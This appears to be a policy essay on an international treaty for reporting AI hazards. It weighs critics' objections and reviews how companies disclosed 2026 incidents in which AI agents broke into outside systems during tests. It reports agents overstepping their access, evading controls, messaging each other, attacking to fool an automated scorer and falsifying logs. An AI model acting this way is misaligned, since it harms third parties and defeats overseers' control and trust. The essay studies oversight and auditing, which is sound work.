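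Nuclear diplomacy was no faster. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting at the Pugwash conferences in 1957, and Gardels credits the conferences with helping to bring about several arms control agreements. The earliest he lists, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, came six years later, in 1963.

A delay like that could ruin a treaty built around computing thresholds. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued through five years of negotiation, a model that took 10^24 operations at the start would take about 4 × 10^21 by the end, too few for their draft to ban or monitor it.

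A duty to report hazards would go out of date more slowly, because it depends on what a model can do and not on how much computation went into it. Negotiators could also put any numerical thresholds in an annex that experts may change without reopening the treaty. The proposals Scholefield and colleagues reviewed call for revisions at intervals ranging from a year to "every couple of months". Governments can apply a treaty provisionally while their parliaments consider it, and a draft prepared in advance would save time if a serious accident suddenly made governments willing to sign. These measures might save years, but governments must still be willing to sign, and Scher and colleagues say plainly that they aren't yet.

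### States that stay outside

The United States and China, where most frontier developers work, may not join a reporting treaty. Neither was among the signatories when the Finnish president's office published the leaders' call on 21 September, although the call remained open for others to endorse. A year earlier, Transformer had identified American opposition as the main obstacle to the red lines proposal. A treaty between only the 20 countries that did sign would miss most of the hazards it was meant to cover.

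Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions in reserve. That is plausible, but getting the United States and China to join is harder. IDAIS's idea of conditional market access offers some help. If enough large markets admitted only models whose developers reported hazards to the treaty body, American and Chinese companies might comply to keep their customers. Like the EU's law, this condition would have little effect on models that companies kept for their own use. It would also fail if a company's government forbade it to report.

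A reporting treaty is weakened less than a ban when some states stay out. A single country outside a ban could build the system that the members had agreed not to build, and their restraint would have achieved little. But a member's warning is still useful when another country sends none. Twenty countries could also use a small treaty to test the reporting forms, secure storage and inspections before a larger power joined, although they would have few frontier developers to test them with.

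### What a treaty would do about the server flaws

Under the illustrative clause, the developer would have to tell its government about the server flaws within a day, and the government would have to notify the international body within three more days. The notification could leave out the flaws themselves and perhaps the name of the software. The body could then tell every member that a model had found serious weaknesses in common server software, and that their technicians should be ready to install a fix. Some attackers would hear of the warning and start searching for the flaws, so the body might reasonably restrict it to national security teams at first. Even so, countries with no AI company would know about the danger within days.

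The October letter would require no report, because the model has not escaped. The auditors proposed by Scholefield and colleagues might discover the model's ability by testing it themselves, if it was large enough for the treaty to cover. The IDAIS participants had already named the ability to conduct cyberattacks as a red line, so the model would probably have crossed an early-warning threshold and the developer would have to give its national authority an explanation. The MIRI draft might have barred the developer from training the model at all. But if the model was older than the agreement, inspectors counting chips would see nothing unusual while the model searched for flaws.

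The hardest case is a government that wants to use the flaws against another country. It would have to break the treaty by sending no notification, then sign a false declaration a few weeks later. The body could question it at any time and, if the answers left reasonable doubt, send inspectors to read the developer's test logs. A government planning an attack might accept those risks, particularly if it thought it could keep the logs from the inspectors. But it would also need the developer's staff to stay quiet, and each of them would know that their government had lied to the other members.

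## The case against giving such information to an international body

The US government does not want a treaty on reporting AI hazards and would prefer international bodies to stay out of governing AI. Its view matters most because American companies develop most of the leading models. Several think tanks share parts of this view. But few of these critics have written specifically about hazard reports. They objected to global regulation, a scientific panel or a European law on software flaws, so anyone making the full case has to combine arguments from several disputes.

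### Sovereignty

Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). He also dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'" as an ideological fixation, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

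US officials have held this position since. The United Nations reported that when the General Assembly appointed its scientific panel in February 2026, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote "with sovereignty in mind" and objected to the panel "as currently constituted". She urged the UN to return to core missions such as peace and security. Later that month, Kratsios told other governments that AI governance "must be local" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In November, President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (News, *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). In the same speech, he said of the technology that "we have to watch it".

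The argument behind these statements is about who should make the rules on AI. Those rules involve trade-offs between safety, growth and national defence, and voters can remove a government that gets them wrong but not the staff of an international body. Kratsios adds that centralising control in the name of safety makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny. A government might also reasonably fear that a promise to report would lead to restrictions later, as it would under Scher and colleagues' plan.

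The official statements explicitly reject regulation, control and governance, but none mentions a duty to report hazards. The United States doesn't reject every UN process either. In its *Explanation of vote* from the same General Assembly session, it joined the consensus on a UN working group on the security of digital technologies, while insisting that the permanent forum due to follow must not bring "exorbitant costs". It has also agreed to exchange warnings with China.

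But the United States voted against the UN panel even though the panel had no power to regulate anyone. It would probably also oppose a duty to report hazards to a UN body, even one that placed no limits on AI development. The words "as currently constituted" do not rule out a different body, though no official appears to have described one that the United States would accept.

The best reply is that signing a treaty is itself a sovereign decision, which a government can usually reverse. A duty to report removes the option of staying silent about a danger that may reach other countries, and those countries have sovereignty too. It also fits the mission that the American delegate recommended to the UN, because a prompt warning could stop a government from mistaking an accidental intrusion for an attack. The reply is weaker for inspections, since a government that lets foreign officials read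 a developer's test logs gives up real control. A later section covers how much control states have given up under nuclear, biological and environmental treaties, and what others got in return.

### Security

A body that collected reports on dangerous capabilities would be an attractive target for spies and criminals. Cybersecurity experts raised a similar objection in 2023 to the EU's proposed Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. The draft would have required software publishers to tell government agencies about an unpatched flaw within 24 hours of its exploitation.

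The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023) warned that dozens of agencies would have a live database of unrepaired software, a "tempting target" for intruders. It said intruders had already stolen information about flaws from some of the world's best protected institutions. Leaving out the technical details would not solve the problem, it argued, because a skilful person can reconstruct a flaw after learning that it exists. The digital rights group EFF, which put the number of experts behind the letter at 56, added that governments might put the reported flaws into their own "offensive arsenals".

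Each additional copy of the reports raises the risk of a breach. Suppose, for illustration, that each office holding them has a 2% chance of a serious breach in any year, independent of the others. If the body forwards full reports to 20 governments, the chance that at least one of those governments suffers a breach in a given year is about 33%. A single breach could also expose reports from every frontier developer, whereas a break-in at one company exposes only that company's secrets.

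Spies might get the information by working for the international body rather than breaking into it. Ukraine's delegate said the country abstained from the vote on the UN panel partly because the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian state institutions and helped to run a large state-owned bank. The panel handles no secrets at present, but any body that handled them and had staff from rival countries would face the same suspicion.

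The critics' best example of reports reaching a state's hackers is China's 2021 rules on reporting software flaws. In *Sleight of hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found that the rules give China's main intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, access to flaws that earlier regulations had not captured. According to Duo's *How Security Flaws Became a National Resource in China*, at least one foreign company that complied said it received no reports in return about flaws that others had found in its products. In 2017, before those rules, the security company Recorded Future found that a Chinese national database was holding back critical flaws for use in offensive operations.

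However, the experts who wrote to the EU accepted some reporting. They suggested that publishers report a flaw within 72 hours of releasing a fix, and that the law forbid agencies from using the reports for spying or attacks. The EU kept the 24-hour deadline in the law it adopted in 2024, but allowed the national office that first receives a report to delay passing it on for good security reasons. An AI body could be even more cautious by holding only a short warning and leaving the details with the developer.

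The risk also depends on the hazard being reported. A report that a model deceived its testers would be of very little use to a criminal, but a description of how a model helped to design a pathogen could help one cause a catastrophe. Much of the answer to the security objection depends on whether a body can check a report without holding the dangerous part, which a later section covers.

### Competition

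Even a report that no attacker could use might help a competitor, because it reveals that a capability is achievable and roughly when a particular company achieved it. Trump has warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel reported by VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation harder.

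American officials also think that Chinese companies are already copying American models. In the spring of 2026 the White House science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems", according to the Los Angeles Times. Distilling a model means training a new one on its answers, which can reproduce much of its performance at a fraction of the cost. The office said that the copiers deliberately remove the original's safeguards, though it did not accuse the Chinese government of approving the practice. A hazard report wouldn't contain the answers that copiers need, but they could learn from it which abilities were worth copying. If the model was unreleased, a rival might first learn of it from the report.

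Chinese officials also suspect American motives. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the newspaper that they naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". Four people who attended the 2024 Geneva talks said the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, which it saw as another attempt to hold China back.

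Daniel Remler, who took part in those talks for the State Department, doubts that Chinese experts were as uninterested in the risks as they claimed. Some Americans also worry that Beijing pleads weakness in negotiations to win concessions, as they think it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. Each government can therefore suspect that the other would gain more from the same agreement.

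Regular declarations would reveal more to rivals than occasional warnings would. If China declared its computing power every quarter, Washington could see how well its chip controls were working and where to tighten them. If American companies declared what share of their research AI was doing, Beijing would learn how fast American AI research was speeding up. A scientific panel would want these figures because of what they reveal about each country's progress, and governments would want to hide them for the same reason. Each side would also fear that the other had left its most important project out of its declaration. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes American speculation about a secret Chinese programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere", although most insiders quoted by the newspaper take China's stated focus on practical applications at face value.

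Supporters of reporting can reply that a developer can warn of a hazard without revealing how it trained the model, and that companies announce many of their capabilities to attract customers. An international body could also publish combined totals instead of each company's figures. But with so few frontier developers, a rival might work out the missing numbers by subtracting the ones it already knew. The competition objection is therefore stronger against declarations than against warnings alone, at least until someone shows that outsiders can confirm a figure without seeing the records behind it.

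### An official version of the science

Some critics accept that governments need evidence but don't want an international body to summarise it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns against regulation, attacked the idea of an "IPCC for AI" after Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. Its *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* repeats criticisms of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel: that its reports stress risks and play down uncertainty and good news, that scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments fill the author teams with people who share their politics. It also warns that companies could end up needing an AI panel's approval before selling their models.

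These worries are more serious for AI than for the climate in one respect, because the evidence is newer and goes out of date faster. Suppose a panel concluded that current models gave novices little help with biological weapons. Officials might still be quoting it a year later, when newer models had made it false. An early alarm could also remain in law long after researchers had shown it to be unfounded. Scientists who disagreed would have to argue against a document that governments treated as settled.

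Confidential reports would make such errors harder to correct. A climate scientist who doubts the IPCC can usually examine the studies it cites. If an AI panel based its conclusions on test results kept secret to guard against spies, outside critics could not redo the analysis.

The think tank's prediction about approving models has not come true so far. No international body has that power, and the UN panel is not allowed to prescribe policy. The complaint about pessimism seems to conflict with other critics' claim that the IPCC softens its findings to please governments. Both could be right about different passages, since any single summary of a large field will leave out someone's view.

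A panel can reduce the danger of groupthink by publishing its disagreements. The National Taxpayers Union's *How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role* asks the UN panel to publish them instead of presenting the "majoritarian view", so even some advocates of small government accept a panel on the right terms. Britain voted for the panel but urged its members to agree on how to handle disagreements and to make the procedure public. According to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that the *International AI Safety Report* already marks where experts disagree or lack evidence. However, the UN panel requires broad consensus for each finding, which may discourage this, and Bengio's leading role in both assessments gives some support to the worry about groupthink.

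More data may protect better than careful wording. If companies declared the same figures every quarter and the panel published them, sceptics could test the panel's claims about the pace of progress. Without such figures, governments would rely more on what developers choose to say about their own models, which could become an orthodoxy of its own. This argument depends on the declarations being reasonably complete, and the record of other treaties on that point is discussed later.

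### What the critics would do instead

Most of these critics want some oversight. Kratsios favours rules written by each country for particular uses of AI, a national framework passed by Congress, and industry-led security standards. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute thinks sweeping disclosure laws can backfire by producing information that nobody finds useful. In the institute's *Tracking AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, he prefers a narrower federal system for reporting critical incidents that involve specific capabilities. Those reports would go to American officials, who could then decide whether to tell anyone abroad.

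In foreign relations, the administration prefers partners it chooses itself. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, offered "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies at a summit in Washington in June, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The incident channel with China fits this preference. Before September's summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the two governments still announced the channel. The Chinese state-run Global Times wants Washington to join the UN process, but even its *Why the US shows little interest in global AI governance* (2026) proposed that the two countries begin with notifications of major incidents.

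Companies could fill part of the remaining gap by publishing information about hazards themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos. This needs no new institution, and the company can choose wording that helps defenders more than attackers. But a country without an AI company would learn only what developers chose to publish, and little compels them to publish.

Kratsios said in New Delhi that more than three quarters of the billion people who use America's leading AI platforms live outside the United States. Under the arrangements he prefers, those users' governments would learn of a hazard in an American model only if the company or the US government chose to tell them.

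### Repairing servers at home first

In the server-software case, the critics would want the developer to tell only the software's maintainers and its own government until a fix was ready. The government could then ask for an early copy of the fix and install it in hospitals, power companies and its own agencies. Installing it early matters because once a fix is public, attackers can compare the new version with the old one and work out what the flaw was, which puts any server without the fix in more danger.

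For this kind of hazard, the critics are largely right to oppose sharing the details. An international body couldn't write the fix, so it has little need to see the flaws. But other countries would still benefit from a warning without the details, even if it came only a day before the release. Such short notice would give attackers little time to search for the flaws.

The weakness of repairing at home first is that it has no obvious end. If a government delayed the public release by a week, other countries could not tell whether it was protecting its hospitals or breaking into foreign servers. It could also cite the need to protect hospitals if it kept the flaws secret for longer.

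American officials might also see the policy differently if the developer were Chinese and the Chinese government repaired its own servers first, while American hospitals kept running the same software without a warning.

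## Do companies disclose hazards when little compels them?

Opponents of an international body would mostly leave it to companies to publish what they find, and supporters of a purely scientific panel would also rely on what companies volunteer. Five episodes in 2026 give some idea of what companies would disclose under either approach. In each, an AI model got into an outside organisation's computer systems while its developer or a contractor was testing the model. Little in American law required the developers to tell anyone.

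| | Date of the event | When the developer knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned | Who disclosed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face |
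| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though it could not reach one of the three | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta, one company | Unknown | Apparently late July | Unknown | 5 August | The Information, a technology news site |
| Google, three companies | May | July | Unknown | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |

Only Anthropic told the public before a victim, a journalist or a politician did. These cases are also an easier test of openness than hazards are, because each had a victim that might have noticed and complained.

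### Companies that did not know

Some of the delay came from ignorance. When Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, the company knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to its technical report, OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that the attackers were its own agents. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day.

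Anthropic took longer to discover its own incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's announcement prompted the company to review 141,006 of its test runs. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day the company had found six runs, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

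The tests belonged to Irregular, an outside company that several developers use. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular had realised the test systems were connected to the internet. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late July Irregular told four developers about breaches during its tests and described them all as one issue. Anthropic had notified Irregular on 27 July, so Anthropic's review probably led to some of the other discoveries. If so, Hugging Face's decision to publish helped expose events at companies it had no connection with.

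A duty to report within a set time of discovery would not have shortened these periods, because the companies had not yet discovered anything to report. To shorten them, the companies would have had to monitor their tests more closely or review the records sooner.

OpenAI was partly aware, however. In late May one of its teams saw agents using an internal tool to leave each other messages, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged similar activity, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but says the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not grasped their significance.

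These warnings matter more for a reporting system than the attack itself because they revealed a hazard several weeks before it caused serious damage outside OpenAI. Agents were already getting round the controls on them. OpenAI first described the message board publicly at a security conference on 5 August, about ten weeks after its team had seen it. A reporting period that began with the first recorded observation would have started about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, while one that began when senior managers understood the problem would have started after the attack.

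OpenAI did report one part of the problem quickly. On 5 July it found that agents had taken control of software supplied by another company, and it told the supplier about the flaw the next day. Software companies have long warned each other about flaws, but nobody had a comparable custom of reporting that AI agents were evading their controls.

### Companies that knew and did not tell

Google's case is the clearest example of a company choosing not to disclose. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Irregular informed Google at the end of July about incidents in May, while The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports that Google says it detected them in July. Google confirmed the incidents publicly on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. Its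 competitors had by then been disclosing similar incidents for weeks, and *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) described Google as one of the only AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse.

Google told the three companies concerned but has not said when. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* quotes Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering, as saying that Google "ensured the three entities were made aware". Google argued that it did not need to tell the public because Gemini stopped in all three cases and nobody was harmed.

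That argument has some force, since a company that published every harmless slip would make the important ones harder to find. But the public can learn about the model's behaviour from whether it stopped, and other developers needed to know that a shared testing arrangement had failed. The case most like a hazard, since it stopped short of harm, also took the longest to become public after the developer knew, at about seven weeks. One case can't establish a pattern, but this delay is what one would expect if companies judged for themselves what was serious enough to mention.

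The Medicare case combines both causes. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read files that weren't public. The government learned of this 84 days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of official correspondence released on 23 November, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the event internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of a vast number of agent runs. Up to 55 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew, and at least 29 passed afterwards.

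OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm would waste the recipient's time. But Anthropic took three days to begin telling the organisations its models had affected, and OpenAI itself told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. A two-line message in August, with details to follow, would have let Australian officials examine the portal four weeks earlier.

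OpenAI also sent the warning to the wrong place, a mailbox meant for security tips from the public. It sent the email at 2.42am, and staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called both the delay and the manner of the notification unacceptable.

Albanese's government was not especially quick either. The agency that runs Medicare took five days to confirm the flaw, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it. On 18 September the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. Australians learned of the breach from Albanese on 23 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The government was therefore responsible for at least some of the final 13 days of public silence. A staffed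 contact point for AI reports would have cheaply removed part of this delay, whether or not any law required the report.

By 18 September OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents and set deadlines for itself. According to press reports quoted in the Australian emails, it would publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those that needed a minor investigation within 12. If the longer period had run from 12 August, the Medicare breach would have become public by 28 August. But OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, which weakens the deadline.

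Meta's case is hard to classify because many dates are missing. Mann broke the story in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, using information from unnamed people. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) dates the company's confirmation to 5 August. According to Financial Express' *How Meta’s AI breached a real-world corporate network*, Meta said that Irregular had notified it immediately after the incident. That fits Irregular's account of notices in late July only if the breach was recent or "immediately" meant as soon as Irregular found out. In either case, Meta may have known for only a week or so and might have been about to announce the breach anyway.

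Two days later, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask for the missing facts. She requested a time-stamped account of when Meta detected the activity and when it notified those affected. She also asked whether Meta had told any federal agency, and whether any of its models had broken out before without Meta saying so. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that Meta had already promised a "full retrospective". A senator's letter does not by itself compel a reply, so Meta could choose whether to answer.

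### What the companies volunteered

There is also good evidence that companies will disclose damaging facts. Anthropic's report is the strongest example, because neither Irregular nor the two victims Anthropic had reached had known about the incidents. Anthropic could probably have stayed quiet for some time, but it published six days after finding them. It admitted that one of its models had recognised that its target was real and continued the attack.

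Anthropic also defends itself in the report, describing the events as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment and listing several ways they differed from OpenAI's. Readers had no independent account to compare this with at the time. Anthropic said it was discussing an outside review with METR, including access to all the transcripts.

OpenAI gave outsiders more access. It published a preliminary account on 21 July and added updates over the following week (OpenAI, 2026). On 26 August it published a 37-page report that disclosed much that a company might prefer to hide, including that the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and that its training may have rewarded some of the behaviour that led to the attack. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a separate 91-page analysis the same day. OpenAI had given them about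 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning.

OpenAI had said that its models attacked Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to a test. An outside analysis by METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. This is more worrying, and it suggests that a sincere company report can still be wrong about something important. A scientific panel relying only on OpenAI's first account would have repeated the mistake.

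OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. That left out the warnings in May and June, and the week in which OpenAI failed to realise that its agents were responsible. The public still has only OpenAI's word for when it knew. Forlini also points out that OpenAI's report omits the instructions given to the agents and has less technical evidence than Hugging Face's account.

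OpenAI also had little chance of keeping the matter private. Hugging Face had told both the police and the public, and its investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server. By the time the long report came out, Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena. OpenAI deserves credit for the detail it provided, but it was explaining an attack that was already public.

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April is better evidence of what a company does with a hazard that only its own staff have seen. But announcing such a model also advertises its capabilities. A harder test would be whether a company discloses a finding that makes it look careless and does nothing to promote its model.

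### Scores for transparency and kept promises

The most direct study of whether companies keep their promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scores 16 companies on eight commitments they made under President Biden, one of which was to share information about risks with governments and each other. The scores are based on what the companies had made public, using a detailed scoring guide for each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

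A company with excellent security could still score zero here if it published nothing about it. The scores are therefore quite a good guide to how much companies tell the public when they have only promised to, but a poor guide to how safely they behave.

One of those promises was to publish a safety report with every major new model more powerful than the current best. Fortune (2025) found that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, apparently breaking the pledge. Google published a short report later that month.

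The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 developers scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models and business practices. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed some questions and added companies, which may explain part of the fall. Companies disclosed especially little about the computing power they use for training and the effects of their models after release. A scientific panel would want regular declarations to cover both.

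The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, included an indicator on reporting serious incidents and notifying governments in the winter 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. Eight outside experts graded eight developers using this and 34 other indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest overall grade, a C+, and five of the eight developers received a D or D-minus. The experts graded groups of indicators together, so these grades do not show how each company did on incident reporting and notification alone.

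All three assessments came out before the events of 2026. All three show that disclosure varies greatly between companies that face much the same rules, so it is risky to judge the industry by its most open members. None of them compares the hazards a company found with those it reported.

### The hazards nobody has heard about

The 2026 cases don't allow that comparison either. Each became public because a victim, a developer, a journalist or a government spoke up. A hazard that a company kept to itself or never noticed would not appear in the table. The five cases therefore don't show whether the industry hides almost nothing else or a great deal.

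Anthropic's count of six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is the closest thing to a rate. It covers only one kind of event in one company's cybersecurity tests, and it is accurate only if Anthropic's own search found every such event.

To answer this question, an outsider would need to compare a company's dated internal record of hazards with a list of what it reported, to whom and when. Suppose a developer recorded 40 serious hazards in a year and reported 30 of them, or 75%. If outside reviewers then found ten more in its test transcripts that its staff had missed, the reported share would fall to 30 out of 50, or 60%. The company would need stronger duties or incentives to report the ten hazards it withheld, and better monitoring to find the ten it missed.

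Researchers would need such figures from several developers, including secretive ones, because companies that volunteered would probably have little to hide. They would also need figures from before and after a reporting law took effect.

Testing companies could answer a smaller part of this question almost immediately. Irregular worked for at least four of the main developers and knows when it told each of them about the breaches. If testers published the dates of these notices after a fixed delay, without technical details, anyone could work out how long each developer knew about a breach before telling the public.

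## Can an unreported hazard be detected?

Unreported AI hazards are harder to detect than many older dangers. A developer can only report a hazard after someone has run a test and understood the result, whereas a stock of plutonium is physically present even if no one has weighed it. The evidence of an AI hazard may be a few lines in one of several thousand transcripts on the developer's own computers.

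### A duty to report needs a duty to test

A developer that never asks its model to look for flaws in server software can truthfully declare that it found none. To close this gap, the law would have to specify which dangers developers must test for, when they must test (for instance, before staff start using a model inside the company and again after further training), and how hard they must try. Testers would need to record every run, including abandoned ones, because otherwise a developer could stop a test when the results began to look bad and call it unfinished.

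Effort is the hardest of these to write into a rule. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond the settings of the test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the science of auditing lags behind the talk about it. She writes that companies don't usually make standardised, falsifiable claims about risk, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control. Her argument is strong for loss of control but weaker for server flaws, because a tester can check a flaw by trying to exploit it. A duty to test could reasonably start with cyberattacks and other dangers that testers already know how to measure.

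### How many records an auditor has to read

Suppose a developer keeps a record of every test, and an auditor may pick records at random. There are N records, and D of them describe hazards that the developer wrongly withheld. If the auditor reads n records, the chance that any one withheld record escapes is 1 − n/N, and the chance that all D escape is roughly (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to b, the risk of a complete miss that the auditor will accept, gives

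n ≈ N(1 − b^(1/D))

Nuclear inspectors use the same approximation. For 400 records and a 5% risk of missing everything, it gives these figures:

| Records wrongly withheld | Records the auditor must read | Share of all records |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56 | 14% |
| 8 | 125 | 31% |
| 2 | 311 | 78% |
| 1 | 380 | 95% |

Sampling therefore works well for catching a developer that habitually conceals hazards, but poorly for catching one that hides a single hazard. That hazard could be the most important one, such as a set of server flaws that a government has asked a normally honest developer to keep secret.

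Real archives are also much larger. An auditor sampling Anthropic's 141,006 test runs at random would have had to read about 55,400 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the six break-ins the company found in July.

In practice, an auditor would start with the tests most likely to show danger and use AI to search the rest. METR and Redwood Research did this when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face, for which they had only six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They acknowledged that their AI agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong. The formula leaves out this kind of error. If a reader recognises a hazard only 80% of the time,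 an auditor who reads all 400 records still has a 20% chance of missing the only one that shows a hazard.

The formula also assumes that the auditor has a complete list of tests. If the developer left the damaging ones off, the auditor could read every record on the list and find nothing.

### When it pays to report

A sample that is too small to find a single secret may still discourage a developer from keeping one. A developer that cared only about its own costs would report a hazard if

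cost of reporting < chance of getting caught × loss if caught

A developer's losses from reporting a hazard include delay, embarrassment and any help the report gives to competitors. If those losses total 20 and the loss from being caught not reporting is 100, in the same units, the developer gains by reporting only when the chance of getting caught is above 20%. If confidentiality and a promise of no fine cut the losses from reporting to 10, the developer gains by reporting when that chance is above 10%.

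An auditor who reads 125 of the 400 records has a 31% chance of finding a single withheld one. That is far too low to certify that the developer's reports are complete, but it is well above the 20% at which reporting becomes the developer's better option. Reading just over 80 records would be enough to exceed that threshold, and just over 40 would be enough if lenient treatment halved the cost of reporting. Leniency towards those who report can therefore save inspectors a lot of work.

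Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that a state can persuade offenders to report themselves by setting the penalty for a reported offence slightly below what they would expect to pay, on average, if they stayed silent. This deters offenders about as well as before. The state saves the expense of finding those who report themselves, and they accept a certain, smaller penalty instead of risking a large one. The scheme depends on a real chance of detection, which is a reason to combine confidential reporting with inspections rather than rely on either alone.

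It also depends on the offender knowing about the offence. A developer can avoid finding out by not looking, which is another reason to require testing. And if reporting would hurt a developer more than getting caught, inspection will not help. A developer whose release is worth billions of dollars will not worry much about California's maximum fine of $1 million, so nearly all of its expected loss from getting caught would have to come from lawsuits, lost customers and public anger.

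### Logs that reveal tampering

Auditors need a list of tests that the developer cannot quietly edit. One old and cheap way to make one uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any record into a short string of characters. If anyone changes a single letter of the record, the string changes completely, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the record. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, proposed linking such strings into a chain. For a developer's tests, it would work like this:

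1. When the first test ends, the system saves the record and computes its hash, say 7c1f. (Real ones are much longer.)
2. When the second test ends, the system adds 7c1f to the new record and hashes the two together, which gives e20a.
3. After the third test, it adds e20a to the third record and gets 95b3.
4. That evening the developer sends 95b3 to an outside office, which stores it with the date.
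5. A year later an auditor asks for the three records and repeats the calculation. If someone has deleted or altered the second record, the result will not be 95b3.

The chain fixes the list from which an auditor samples. It also fixes dates, so a developer in the server-software case could not later claim that its testers found the flaws in June if the log entry was dated April.

But a chain protects only the records entered into it. A tester could run a test that might reveal a hazard on a machine outside the logging system, or enter a false result at the time. An AI agent might falsify its log, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A developer that sent a hash only once a month would have up to a month to rewrite its records. More frequent deposits and automatic logging by the test software would close some of these gaps. No frontier developer appears to have announced that it deposits such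 hashes with an outside body.

### Evaluators inside the companies

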